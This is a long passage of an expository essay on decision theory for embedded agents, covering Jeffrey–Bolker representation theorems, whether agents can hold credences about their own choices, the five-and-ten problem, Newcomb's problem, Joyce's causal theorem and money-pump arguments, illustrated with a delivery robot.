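In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) explains that, given averaging, the impartiality axiom is equivalent to the existence of separate measures of probability and value. Bolker compares the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This admission is damaging because the theory's main attraction is that it avoids arbitrary gambles.

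### One ranking, many credences

Even with impartiality, the preferences usually fit many probability functions. Set the desirability of the tautology, the proposition that is true in every possibility, at 0. If P and des represent the agent's preferences, then so do

P*(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A)) and des*(A) = a × des(A)/(1 + c × des(A)),

for any positive number a and any c that keeps 1 + c × des(A) above zero for every proposition. Bolker proved that there are no others. The number a only changes the unit. The number c changes the probabilities, which no other major representation theorem allows. If we also let the zero point move, desirability changes by a fractional linear transformation, (a × des + b)/(c × des + d).

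As an example, let A be "the parcel arrives today" and B "the parcel does not arrive today". Each has probability 0.5, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. Within A, morning and afternoon are equally probable, with desirabilities 2 and 0. Taking a = 1 and c = 0.5 gives the last two columns:

| Proposition | P | des | P* | des* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Today (A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
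| Afternoon | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Morning or not today | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tautology | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Afternoon or not today | 0.75 | −2/3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Not today (B) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both pairs of functions rank the seven propositions in the same order. One agent thinks the parcel is as likely to arrive today as not, while the other thinks arrival is three times as probable as non-arrival but dislikes non-arrival three times as much as it likes arrival. Probability times desirability is the same for both (for A, 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 × 2/3), so the differences in probability and desirability cancel in every average. If no proposition in the algebra is better than "morning" or worse than "not today", c can be anything between −0.5 and 1, and the credence in A anything between 0.25 and 1. The preferences fix credences only in propositions exactly as good as the tautology, such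 as "afternoon".

Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey explained that other theories get unique probabilities by using more preferences, including preferences among gambles that may be causally impossible. In those theories, an agent may have to rank a gamble that yields fine weather if a coin lands heads, although no coin controls the weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about causes, but its preferences reveal less about its probabilities.

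Joyce also argues that when an agent's preferences don't settle which of two propositions is more probable, the agent can compare them incoherently without violating any of Bolker's axioms. For example, it may consider X more probable than Y and not-X more probable than not-Y. The theorem shows that some probability function fits the preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent's actual beliefs have to be probabilistic. Joyce rejects as absurd the reply that a rational agent has only the beliefs its preferences reveal, since a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. He concludes that probabilism needs a defence of its own.

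The ambiguity disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make 1 + c × des(A) negative for some proposition A, so the probabilities are unique and only the zero point and unit of desirability are arbitrary. If desirability has a limit on even one side, the ambiguity remains.

Authors disagree about whether rational preferences can be unbounded. The usual objection is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Joyce takes this as a compelling reason to reject unbounded preferences. Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us build the gamble, because we can't attach chosen probabilities to chosen outcomes. The dispute hardly matters for an embedded agent, because it ranks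 only finitely many propositions and its desirabilities are therefore bounded.

### Two ways to fix the credences

Joyce removes the ambiguity by starting from two rankings, one of preference and one of confidence. The confidence ranking has to satisfy de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability and some structural conditions. A revised impartiality axiom connects the two rankings. Suppose that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Z above both. If it nevertheless prefers "Y or Z" to "X or Z", it must be giving X more weight against Z than it gives Y, so it has to be more confident in X than in Y. Together the rankings determine one probability function. In the parcel example, an agent that is equally confident in A and B must have c = 0. But much of the information about credences now comes from the confidence ranking, so this is no longer a derivation of probabilism from preferences.

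*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) still uses only preferences but adds conditionals to what the agent ranks, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the organisers will cancel the trip". If exactly one of A and B is true, then "if A then X, and if B then Y" has the value P(A) × des(A and X) + P(B) × des(B and Y). Preferences involving such conditionals distinguish the two agents in the table. "If the parcel arrives today, it arrives in the morning" is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the first agent and 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 to the second. A proposition with desirability 0.5 for the first agent has desirability 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 for the second. The first agent is therefore indifferent between the conditional and that proposition, while the second prefers the proposition.

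Bradley proves that such preferences determine a unique probability function and a desirability function that is unique except for its unit. Savage's acts are combinations of conditionals, so Savage's formula and Jeffrey's both follow from the same theory, each for a different kind of prospect. Unlike Savage's theory, Bradley's treats "if the airline cancels the flight, the traveller arrives by plane" as impossible, and the agent doesn't have to rank it.

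The proof needs propositions that behave like fair coin tosses and a strong structural condition called mitigation. Mitigation requires that, for any two propositions, some further circumstance would make the first exactly as good as the second. For example, some accompanying news would have to make "the building burns down" exactly as good as "the parcel arrives by noon". Bradley accepts that the condition is strong but regards it as a technical aid to the proof. Joyce had called a similar assumption in Bradley's earlier work problematic. Mitigation will usually be false for an agent with a short list of propositions.

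### Richness and austerity

*Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory suits an agent that is part of the physical world because it meets two requirements, richness and austerity. Richness means that the theory covers every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself, such as "I will take the short corridor" or "my credence that the battery will last is 0.4". Austerity means that the agent doesn't have to rank anything it considers impossible. Savage's theory meets neither requirement, because it gives the agent no credences about its own acts and makes the agent rank impossible acts.

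The case of the technician who predicts the robot's route shows the advantage. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "the robot takes the short corridor" averages over only the possibilities in which the robot takes it. If the technician predicts correctly 90% of the time, and the fresh battery is worth 10 and its absence 0, the desirability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Samet and Schmeidler give a reason for richness based on interaction. They add an egg seller to Savage's omelette example, who decides whether to sell a good egg or a rotten one. The cook's states describe the seller's act, and the seller's states describe the cook's. To reason about each other's beliefs, they need a common set of states that describe both acts. Each agent's own act is then part of the state, which Savage's theory doesn't allow. Samet and Schmeidler derive probabilities and utilities from a ranking of events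 in such a model, where each state also specifies a consequence.

The algebra's richness doesn't solve every problem that the robot can now describe. One example is the earlier case of the battery that lasts only if the robot's credence that it will last is below 0.5. The algebra can contain both "the battery lasts" and "my credence that it lasts is below 0.5". If the robot is certain that these are either both true or both false, it must give them the same probability. If it gives 0.4 to the first, it must give 0.4 to the second, although the second is true. The axioms permit this because they don't require the robot to know its own credences, but they don't indicate which credence it should adopt.

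### What a finite agent can rank

No finite algebra is atomless. If the robot's finest propositions about the parcel are "morning", "afternoon" and "not today", these are atoms, and the robot has to value them, like Savage's final consequences, without considering the different ways each might come true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends atomlessness by dividing each proposition according to how some coin would land, as others did for Cox's and Savage's theories. But the robot has no preferences about the new propositions, and such preferences would mostly determine its credences.

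The seven propositions in the table show how much is lost when the algebra is finite. Any positive probabilities for "morning", "afternoon" and "not today" that add up to 1 give the same ranking if the desirabilities are, respectively, 0.5 divided by the probability of "morning", 0, and −0.5 divided by the probability of "not today". For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with desirabilities of 5, 0 and −5, fit as well as the original numbers. The preferences in the finite algebra therefore rule out no assignment of positive probabilities, whereas those in the atomless algebra fixed the credence in "afternoon" at 0.25.

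Zoltan Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for preferences among finitely many propositions to have a representation of Jeffrey's kind. The main condition, projectivity, concerns sums in which each term is the product of two differences in desirability and the probabilities of the propositions involved. If such a sum is zero and none of the other terms is negative, the last term cannot be positive. This follows by arithmetic once we have the probabilities and desirabilities, but Fishburn judged that it has "little intuitive appeal" as a condition on preferences. Bolker's uniqueness result also no longer holds. Domotor's theorem therefore shows when a finite agent can be described in Jeffrey's terms, but gives the agent little reason to satisfy the conditions. For infinite algebras that don't meet Bolker's requirements, Domotor used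 an enlarged number system that includes infinitesimals.

The standard theory also assumes that the agent can compare every pair of propositions. A reply to a comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* acknowledges this and suggests keeping propositions as the objects of preference while weakening the axioms.

Another approach treats the atomless algebra as an ideal that the agent moves toward by thinking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) describes a bounded agent that starts with a coarse part of the full algebra and can refine its options. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. They see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

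London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available option has positive expected value if it costs nothing and meets two conditions. The agent's present valuation of the option must equal the valuation it expects to have after refinement, and the agent must think the refined versions may differ in value. Suppose the robot values "take the stairs" at 5. It expects to find one of the two staircases worth 7 and the other worth 3, and would currently be equally likely to use either. The average remains 5, but after refinement the robot can choose the staircase worth 7. If refinement is costly and each step is expected to add less value than the one before, the agent should continue until the expected gain falls below the cost.

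This use of the theory assumes that the agent has probabilities for its own acts and that the full algebra already contains every finer description. It also assumes that desirability is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which Bolker's theorem guarantees only for unbounded preferences. If refinement is equally likely to reveal a value of 1 or −1, the expected value is 0. On the second scale in the table, these values become 2/3 and −2, and the expected value is −2/3 unless the probabilities change too. So whether a present valuation matches the expected one can depend on the choice of representation.

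### Acts the agent rules out

The averaging axiom excludes propositions with probability zero. If B had probability zero and A were better than B, "A or B" would have the same desirability as A, although the axiom puts it strictly lower. Bolker therefore leaves such propositions out of the algebra. But an agent can be certain that it won't perform an act precisely because the act is bad. If a robot is certain that it won't drive down the stairs, "the robot drives down the stairs" drops out of the ranking, and the theory no longer provides a reason against doing it.

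Jeffrey's 1978 version of the axioms keeps these propositions and gives them all the desirability of the tautology. This is no better as a guide to action. If the robot is certain that it will take the long corridor, taking the long corridor is exactly as desirable as the tautology, and the convention makes driving down the stairs equally desirable.

### What the agent controls

Bolker's axioms don't distinguish what the robot can do from what happens to it. They treat "the charging point is free" and "the robot goes to the charging point" alike, as propositions for the robot to rank. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent thinks it can make true, but the theorem provides no test for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the agent's position to that of a third person assessing the agent's options.

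The omission matters when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. In Broome's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they differ, the nasty twin gets 7 and the nice one gets 0. Suppose your twin has a 90% chance of acting as you do. By Jeffrey's formula, being nice has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and being nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Being nice has the higher desirability, although being nasty gets you more whatever your twin does.

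Broome responds by separating valuation from decision. You would be right to welcome the news that you are going to be nice, since your twin probably will be too, and Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome that news is. Whether you should be nice is a further question. Joyce, who has also proved a representation theorem for causal decision theory, agrees that Jeffrey's theory describes rational belief and desire rather than choice. Evidential and causal decision theorists can both use Jeffrey's equation, but evidential theorists use probabilities conditional on the act, while causal theorists use probabilities that reflect what the act would bring about. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* likewise presents the theory as a framework that leaves the decision rule open. The advantage of Jeffrey's theory for embedded agents is therefore that it describes their situation, but it still needs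 to be supplemented with an account of what they control.

Fishburn raises a difficulty that would remain even with a list of available acts. Suppose the robot prefers the long corridor to the short one and is free to take either. "The robot takes the long corridor or the short one" then seems as good as "the robot takes the long corridor", because the robot will take the long one. Under Averaging, the disjunction ranks strictly lower, which makes sense only if the robot gives some probability to taking the corridor it likes less.

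## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own choices

Jeffrey's theory requires the robot to have a credence about which corridor it will take, even while it is deciding. We can call this an act credence, meaning an agent's credence about which of its present options it will choose. Savage's theory has no act credences, and some philosophers think a rational agent shouldn't have any.

### What Savage's theorem leaves out

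Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, breaks the argument from Savage's theorem to probabilism into four premises:

1. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, a unique probability function on events, together with a utility function on consequences, represents them.
2. Every ideally rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
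3. If such a representation exists, it is accurate, so the agent really has those credences.
4. The events are exactly the propositions in which the agent has credences.

Critics usually attack the third premise. Elliott points out that the argument also needs the fourth, which its defenders rarely state, and argues that it is false. Elliott draws the possible worlds as a rectangle divided into six states, with six worlds in each. In every state, the agent performs a certain act in some of the worlds and doesn't perform it in the others. A smaller version, for a robot choosing between two corridors, has two states and four worlds:

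| | The lift is working | The lift is broken |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the long corridor | World 1 | World 2 |
| The robot takes the short corridor | World 3 | World 4 |

In Savage's decision table, each state is a column and an event is a set of states, so every event consists of whole columns. "The robot takes the long corridor" is a row, so it isn't an event. Propositions about consequences have the same problem if they depend on what the agent does. For example, Elliott is highly confident of eating dinner tomorrow, but "I will eat dinner tomorrow" isn't an event in Savage's sense.

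An agent's credences about events can be coherent even if its other credences are not. Suppose the robot's credences about the lift are 0.6 and 0.4 in the two columns, but its credence in each of the two rows is 0.7. The row credences break the probability axioms. The robot's preferences among Savage's acts can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because the only credences they depend on are those about the lift. We could extend the probability function to cover the rows, but Elliott replies that non-probabilistic extensions fit the preferences equally well.

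Giving up act-independence doesn't solve the problem. As long as the agent could either perform or not perform the act in at least one state, the act isn't an event. If there is no such state, the earlier problem of acts that are incompatible with states returns. Jeffrey's algebra contains propositions about acts, but Elliott notes that Jeffrey's theorem supports probabilism only if the algebra contains exactly the propositions in which a rational agent has credences, and that assumption also needs an argument.

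### The case against act credences

Savage's theorem assigns no probabilities to an agent's acts, which is not an omission if agents have no credences about their own acts. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn held in 1977 that they have none, calling it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a similar view. The economist Itzhak Gilboa and the philosopher Huw Price have also supported it. Elliott lists the philosopher Arif Ahmed as another supporter, but *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) lists him as a critic. The thesis usually concerns only the choice the agent is making now, so an agent may still have credences about what it will do next week.

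Spohn argued that bets can't measure an agent's credences about its own acts. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates this with two tickets. Suppose the robot values the long corridor at 10 and the short one at 6, and we offer it a ticket that pays out if it takes the short one. If the ticket costs 10 and pays 15, buying it raises the value of taking the short corridor to 11, so the robot should buy the ticket and go that way. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, buying it raises that value only to 8, so the robot should refuse. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so de Finetti's method requires the robot to treat the tickets alike. The robot's response depends on how much the bet changes its incentive to take the short corridor, so it doesn't show how likely the robot thought that choice was.

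Levi considers a bet on the act that the agent prefers. If the robot prefers the long corridor and bets that it will take it, it can guarantee a win by doing so, so it should pay anything up to the full prize for the bet. If credences are betting rates, its credence that it will take the long corridor is therefore 1. Levi also holds that an act is not an option for an agent that is certain it won't perform it. The long corridor is then the robot's only option, and a rule for choosing the best option cannot exclude anything. Levi accepts that an agent could have credences about its own acts that play no part in calculating expected utilities, but regards them as useless in deliberation.

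Price argues that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about what it will choose, because the choice is up to the agent.

### Replies

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each separately. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she might not change lanes. Similarly, the robot may hesitate to buy the ticket if it might not take the long corridor afterwards. Levi answers that the robot controls both actions and can choose them together. This answer is fair, but Levi's argument still depends on equating credences with betting rates.

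Rabinowicz rejects that equation for bets that affect the outcome being bet on, and so does Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He has a credence before anyone offers him the bet, and the bet would change the credence it was meant to measure.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that avoids the incentive. The agent agrees to trade a ticket at a certain price without any idea whether it will buy or sell. Suppose the ticket pays 10 if the agent performs the act, and the agent's credence that it will do so is 0.7. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At 6 the agent would lose 1 on average by selling, and at 8 it would lose 1 on average by buying. An agent that judges the deal by the worse of the two cases will therefore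 accept only a price of 7. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely so uncertain about which side they will be on, so the method has little practical use, but it does connect act credences with a disposition to bet.

Hájek points out, against Price, that an agent can use its past choices as evidence, just as an onlooker can, and may also notice its own inclinations. The robot, for example, can consult its logs.

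Giving up act credences would also cause problems. Elliott is confident of choosing a caffeinated drink tomorrow, and will be confident afterwards of having chosen one. If deliberation removes act credences, this confidence must vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends, and conditionalization allows neither change.

An agent without credences about its own choices would also lack credences about other propositions. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will worry. The same problem arises when the connection is only probabilistic. Suppose the robot's credence that its battery will last is 0.9 given low speed, 0.1 given full speed, and 0.42 overall. Its credence *p* in choosing low speed must satisfy 0.9*p* + 0.1(1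 − *p*) = 0.42, so *p* = 0.4. To avoid having this credence, the robot would have to give up its overall credence about the battery. An embedded agent's choices are connected with so much of its surroundings that it would have few credences left while deliberating.

Spohn also argued that act credences are useless, because an agent should choose the act it likes best however probable that act is. Joyce agrees that an agent shouldn't reason from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this". In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Joyce replies that we needn't ban act credences to prevent this reasoning, as long as the agent doesn't use them to calculate an act's expected utility.

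Joyce also gives an agent's credences about its own acts a role in deliberation. As an act comes to seem better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide to perform it, and this confidence helps cause the decision. Because the belief is self-fulfilling, the agent can legitimately ignore earlier evidence about what it was likely to do.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Ramsey's model of betting has no credences about the agent's own acts. In that model, an intention isn't a belief, and a belief about the act comes only after the intention. They add that Ramsey's model is easy to extend by giving the agent a digital assistant that predicts its choices. The assistant's credences then count as the agent's own wherever the agent has none.

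*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding with the example of a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control her behaviour. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts that she will go. She bases this prediction on evidence, whereas she would base a decision to go on her reasons for walking.

We could build the robot with a predictor that uses the robot's logs to estimate which corridor it will take. Storing that estimate isn't incoherent in itself, but difficulties arise when the robot uses credences about its own acts to evaluate its options.

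### The five-and-ten problem

Jeffrey's theory gives no guidance about an act that the agent is certain it won't perform. The probability of a result B given an act A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is then 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian agents can hardly avoid such certainty. They are certain of every logical truth, so if they know their own program, they should know what it will do. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so they can be defined even when P(A) is 0. But the agent still needs some way to work out what they should be.

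An agent that uses logical proofs instead can get this badly wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of the bill the program takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10.

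If the program searches for long enough, it takes the $5. Let Q be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of Q. The program finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The program gets $5, so the first half of Q is true.
3. The program doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of Q is true as well.
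4. Therefore, if there is a proof of Q, Q is true. The program can prove this too, by going through the first three steps.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if there is a proof of Q, then Q is true" can also prove Q. The program therefore finds a proof of Q and takes the $5.

The program's logic is valid, and Q is true. But the second half of Q is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what the program would get if it did. Searching for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

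We could instead have the program start with the shortest proofs and act on the first one that gives a value for each bill. It would then take the $10, because it can quickly prove that each bill pays its face value. But if we rewrite the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof may be shorter.

Another proposal is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, since its hardware might fail. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but they may not be useful. Suppose a robot always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Damaged robots tend to have accidents, so the robot expects an accident if it goes right, even if the path on the right is better. Making the agent unsure which problem it faces doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can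 still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

A third approach, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent occasionally take each act at random. If it faces the same choice often enough, it will learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. An agent that takes the $5 bill 1% of the time loses only 5 cents per choice on average, but a robot that drives down the stairs 1% of the time will soon break. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

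Even then, an act can have different results when the agent performs it at random than when the agent chooses it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, but wouldn't hire an agent whose normal policy is to steal. An agent that learned only from its random thefts would underestimate how much choosing to steal hurts its chance of being hired. Agents that learn a joint probability distribution over their actions and observations also have problems with data about rare actions.

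### Newcomb's problem

Even if an agent's conditional probabilities are accurate, philosophers disagree about whether it should use them to choose. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals money:

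| Choice | Million in the box | Box empty | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 1,000,000*q* |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 |

The evidential calculation uses the probability of the million given each choice, 0.9 for one box and 0.1 for both. The causal calculation uses the same credence *q* for both choices, because the agent's choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking both boxes is therefore better by 1,000 for any *q*.

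*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives the general causal formula as U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K). Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and u(A, K) is the utility of performing A if K is true.

Evidential decision theorists can point out that people who take one box usually leave much richer than people who take both. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewarded the one-boxers for being predictable in the right way, and that each one-boxer still left $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists also have to answer the Dutch books mentioned earlier. Fusco (2023) defends their theory against a challenge by Adam Elga, with particular attention to laws of nature as predictors. In the delivery robot's case, the technician can be the predictor.

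The agent's act credences affect *q*, since an agent that expects to take one box should also expect to find the million, but they don't affect which choice has the higher causal expected utility. They do in other problems, such as Murder Lesion, a case by the philosopher Andy Egan that Joyce discusses. You can shoot a king whose death would improve the country, but 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes anyone who has it miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Killing the king has utility 10, missing has −10 and refraining has 0. If your credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it seems better than refraining. But if you decide to shoot, that credence should rise to 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, and the expected utility of shooting falls to −5. If you decide to refrain, the credence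 falls to 0.125, and shooting looks better again.

Egan presents the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory, which seems to recommend shooting. Joyce replies that you should act on your expected utilities only after taking account of the evidence your inclinations give you about whether you have the lesion. You then keep adjusting your act credences until your credence that you have the lesion is 0.5, at which point shooting and refraining are equally good and you may do either. If Joyce is right, act credences have a use, contrary to Spohn.

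You can reach this point in two ways. If you hold fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, you end with a credence of 0.6 that you will shoot. If you hold fixed how likely people are to shoot with and without the lesion, you end with 0.4. The first method suits an agent that thinks the lesion doesn't constrain its choice, and the second suits one that thinks the lesion partly causes its choice. Joyce leans towards the second but has no principled argument against the first. The second also seems better for an embedded agent, whose choices have physical causes.

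### Joyce's theorem for causal decision theory

Joyce published a representation theorem for causal decision theory in 1999. It adds two things to Bolker's theorem. One is the separate ranking of propositions by confidence described earlier, and the other is supposition. The agent has rankings of preference and confidence under the supposition that it performs each act, as well as its ordinary ones. Joyce writes the credence in X on the supposition of A as P(X || A), and requires three things of it:

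- For any one supposition, the credences obey the probability axioms.
- P(A || A) = 1.
- P(X || A) is at least as high as P(A and X).

Ordinary conditional probability meets these requirements. So does imaging, a method due to the philosopher David Lewis. To image on A, we take each possible world in which A is false and move its probability to the most similar world in which A is true. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks that it is equally likely to take one box or both:

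| World | Probability | Given one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the most similar world is the one with the same contents in the opaque box. The 0.05 from "both boxes, million" therefore moves to "one box, million", and the 0.45 from "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty".

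Joyce replaces the probabilities in Jeffrey's formula with probabilities on a supposition. The agent should then choose the act that is most desirable on the supposition that the agent performs that act. This rule is evidential decision theory if supposing is modelled by conditional probability, and causal decision theory if it is modelled by imaging. Both versions keep the advantage of Jeffrey's formula that an act's value does not depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

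The theorem represents the suppositions an agent already makes, but it doesn't determine which ones the agent should make. Joyce maintains that beliefs about what acts cause can't be reduced to conditional probabilities of propositions with no causal content, and he says that he gives no argument for this. The agent must therefore supply its own causal beliefs. The three requirements allow the robot either to hold the technician's prediction fixed or to let it vary when it supposes that it takes the other corridor, so Joyce's theorem, like Savage's, doesn't settle which it should do.

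They also permit the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent's credence that it will take the $10 is 0, the third requirement only rules out negative credences on the supposition that it does. The agent is therefore allowed to suppose that it would get nothing if it took the $10.

Imaging has a further difficulty if the agent knows its program. The same program with the same inputs makes the same choice in every possible world, so there is no most similar world with a different choice for the probability to move to. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent sometimes has to reason about logically impossible situations, which most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover. The problem looks easy to us because we first describe the choice and then ask how different agents would do in it, which separates the agent from the rest of the world. An agent inside the world can't observe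 how the same situation would turn out with a different agent in its place.

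## Money pumps and the axioms of preference

The theorems of Savage, Bolker and Joyce describe agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they don't give an agent a reason to satisfy those axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide one. Each describes a series of trades in which an agent that violates an axiom pays for something it could have kept for free.

### Pumping a cycle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean with three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). A candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title costs her only a little pay each time. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. She starts with A. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, for a $20 bribe each time. She ends with the contract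 she started with and has lost $60.

If the candidate knows about all three offers, she can avoid this. She foresees that she would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would return her to A, $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, so she stops after one trade.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with a pump that works on agents who look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the candidate again starts with A. The dean announces three offers, which he will make in this order until she accepts one:

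1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is a choice between B and A with $20 less. Since she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays the dean to go away, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer. With more offers of the same kind, he could get over $1,000,000 from her.

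Gustafsson doesn't claim that such deans are common. He assumes that whether preferences are rational can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force a loss in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. He also assumes separability, which means that what an agent should choose now depends only on the options still open to it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this second assumption.

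### Independence and continuity

Suppose an agent prefers $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because it might get nothing either way. These preferences violate independence, since a 1/3 chance of $3 million is the same as a 2/3 chance of getting the coin toss.

Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it a 2/3 chance of getting to play the coin toss. An exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for $100. If the agent refuses and the ticket wins, the exploiter will offer it $1 million in place of the toss. The agent knows it would accept, so if it refuses to pay, its ticket becomes a 2/3 chance of $1 million. It prefers the original ticket minus $100, so it pays. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

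The agent pays to prevent an offer it would later gladly accept. A resolute agent would instead plan to refuse both offers and stick to the plan. Gustafsson replies that once the ticket has won, the agent prefers the million, all things considered, so refusing it would be irrational. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences under criticism.

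This pump shows only that an agent which prefers A to B shouldn't have the opposite preference once each is mixed with C at the same odds. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also requires that the agent not be indifferent between the two mixtures. To rule out indifference, Gustafsson assumes completeness, transitivity and a principle about dominated lotteries.

He finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. Consider someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person would pay some fixed sum, say $1, to remove a risk of death, whether the risk is one in a million or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect $1 for removing a tiny risk, but this isn't strictly a money pump because the person gets something in return.

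### Preferential gaps

An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent that was indifferent between them would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it. If the agent still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a gap. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out when tests of this kind reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

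An agent with this gap might swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus $1. But it might also refuse either trade, so an exploiter can't rely on it. Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of four offers, again ending as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent starts with the egg:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

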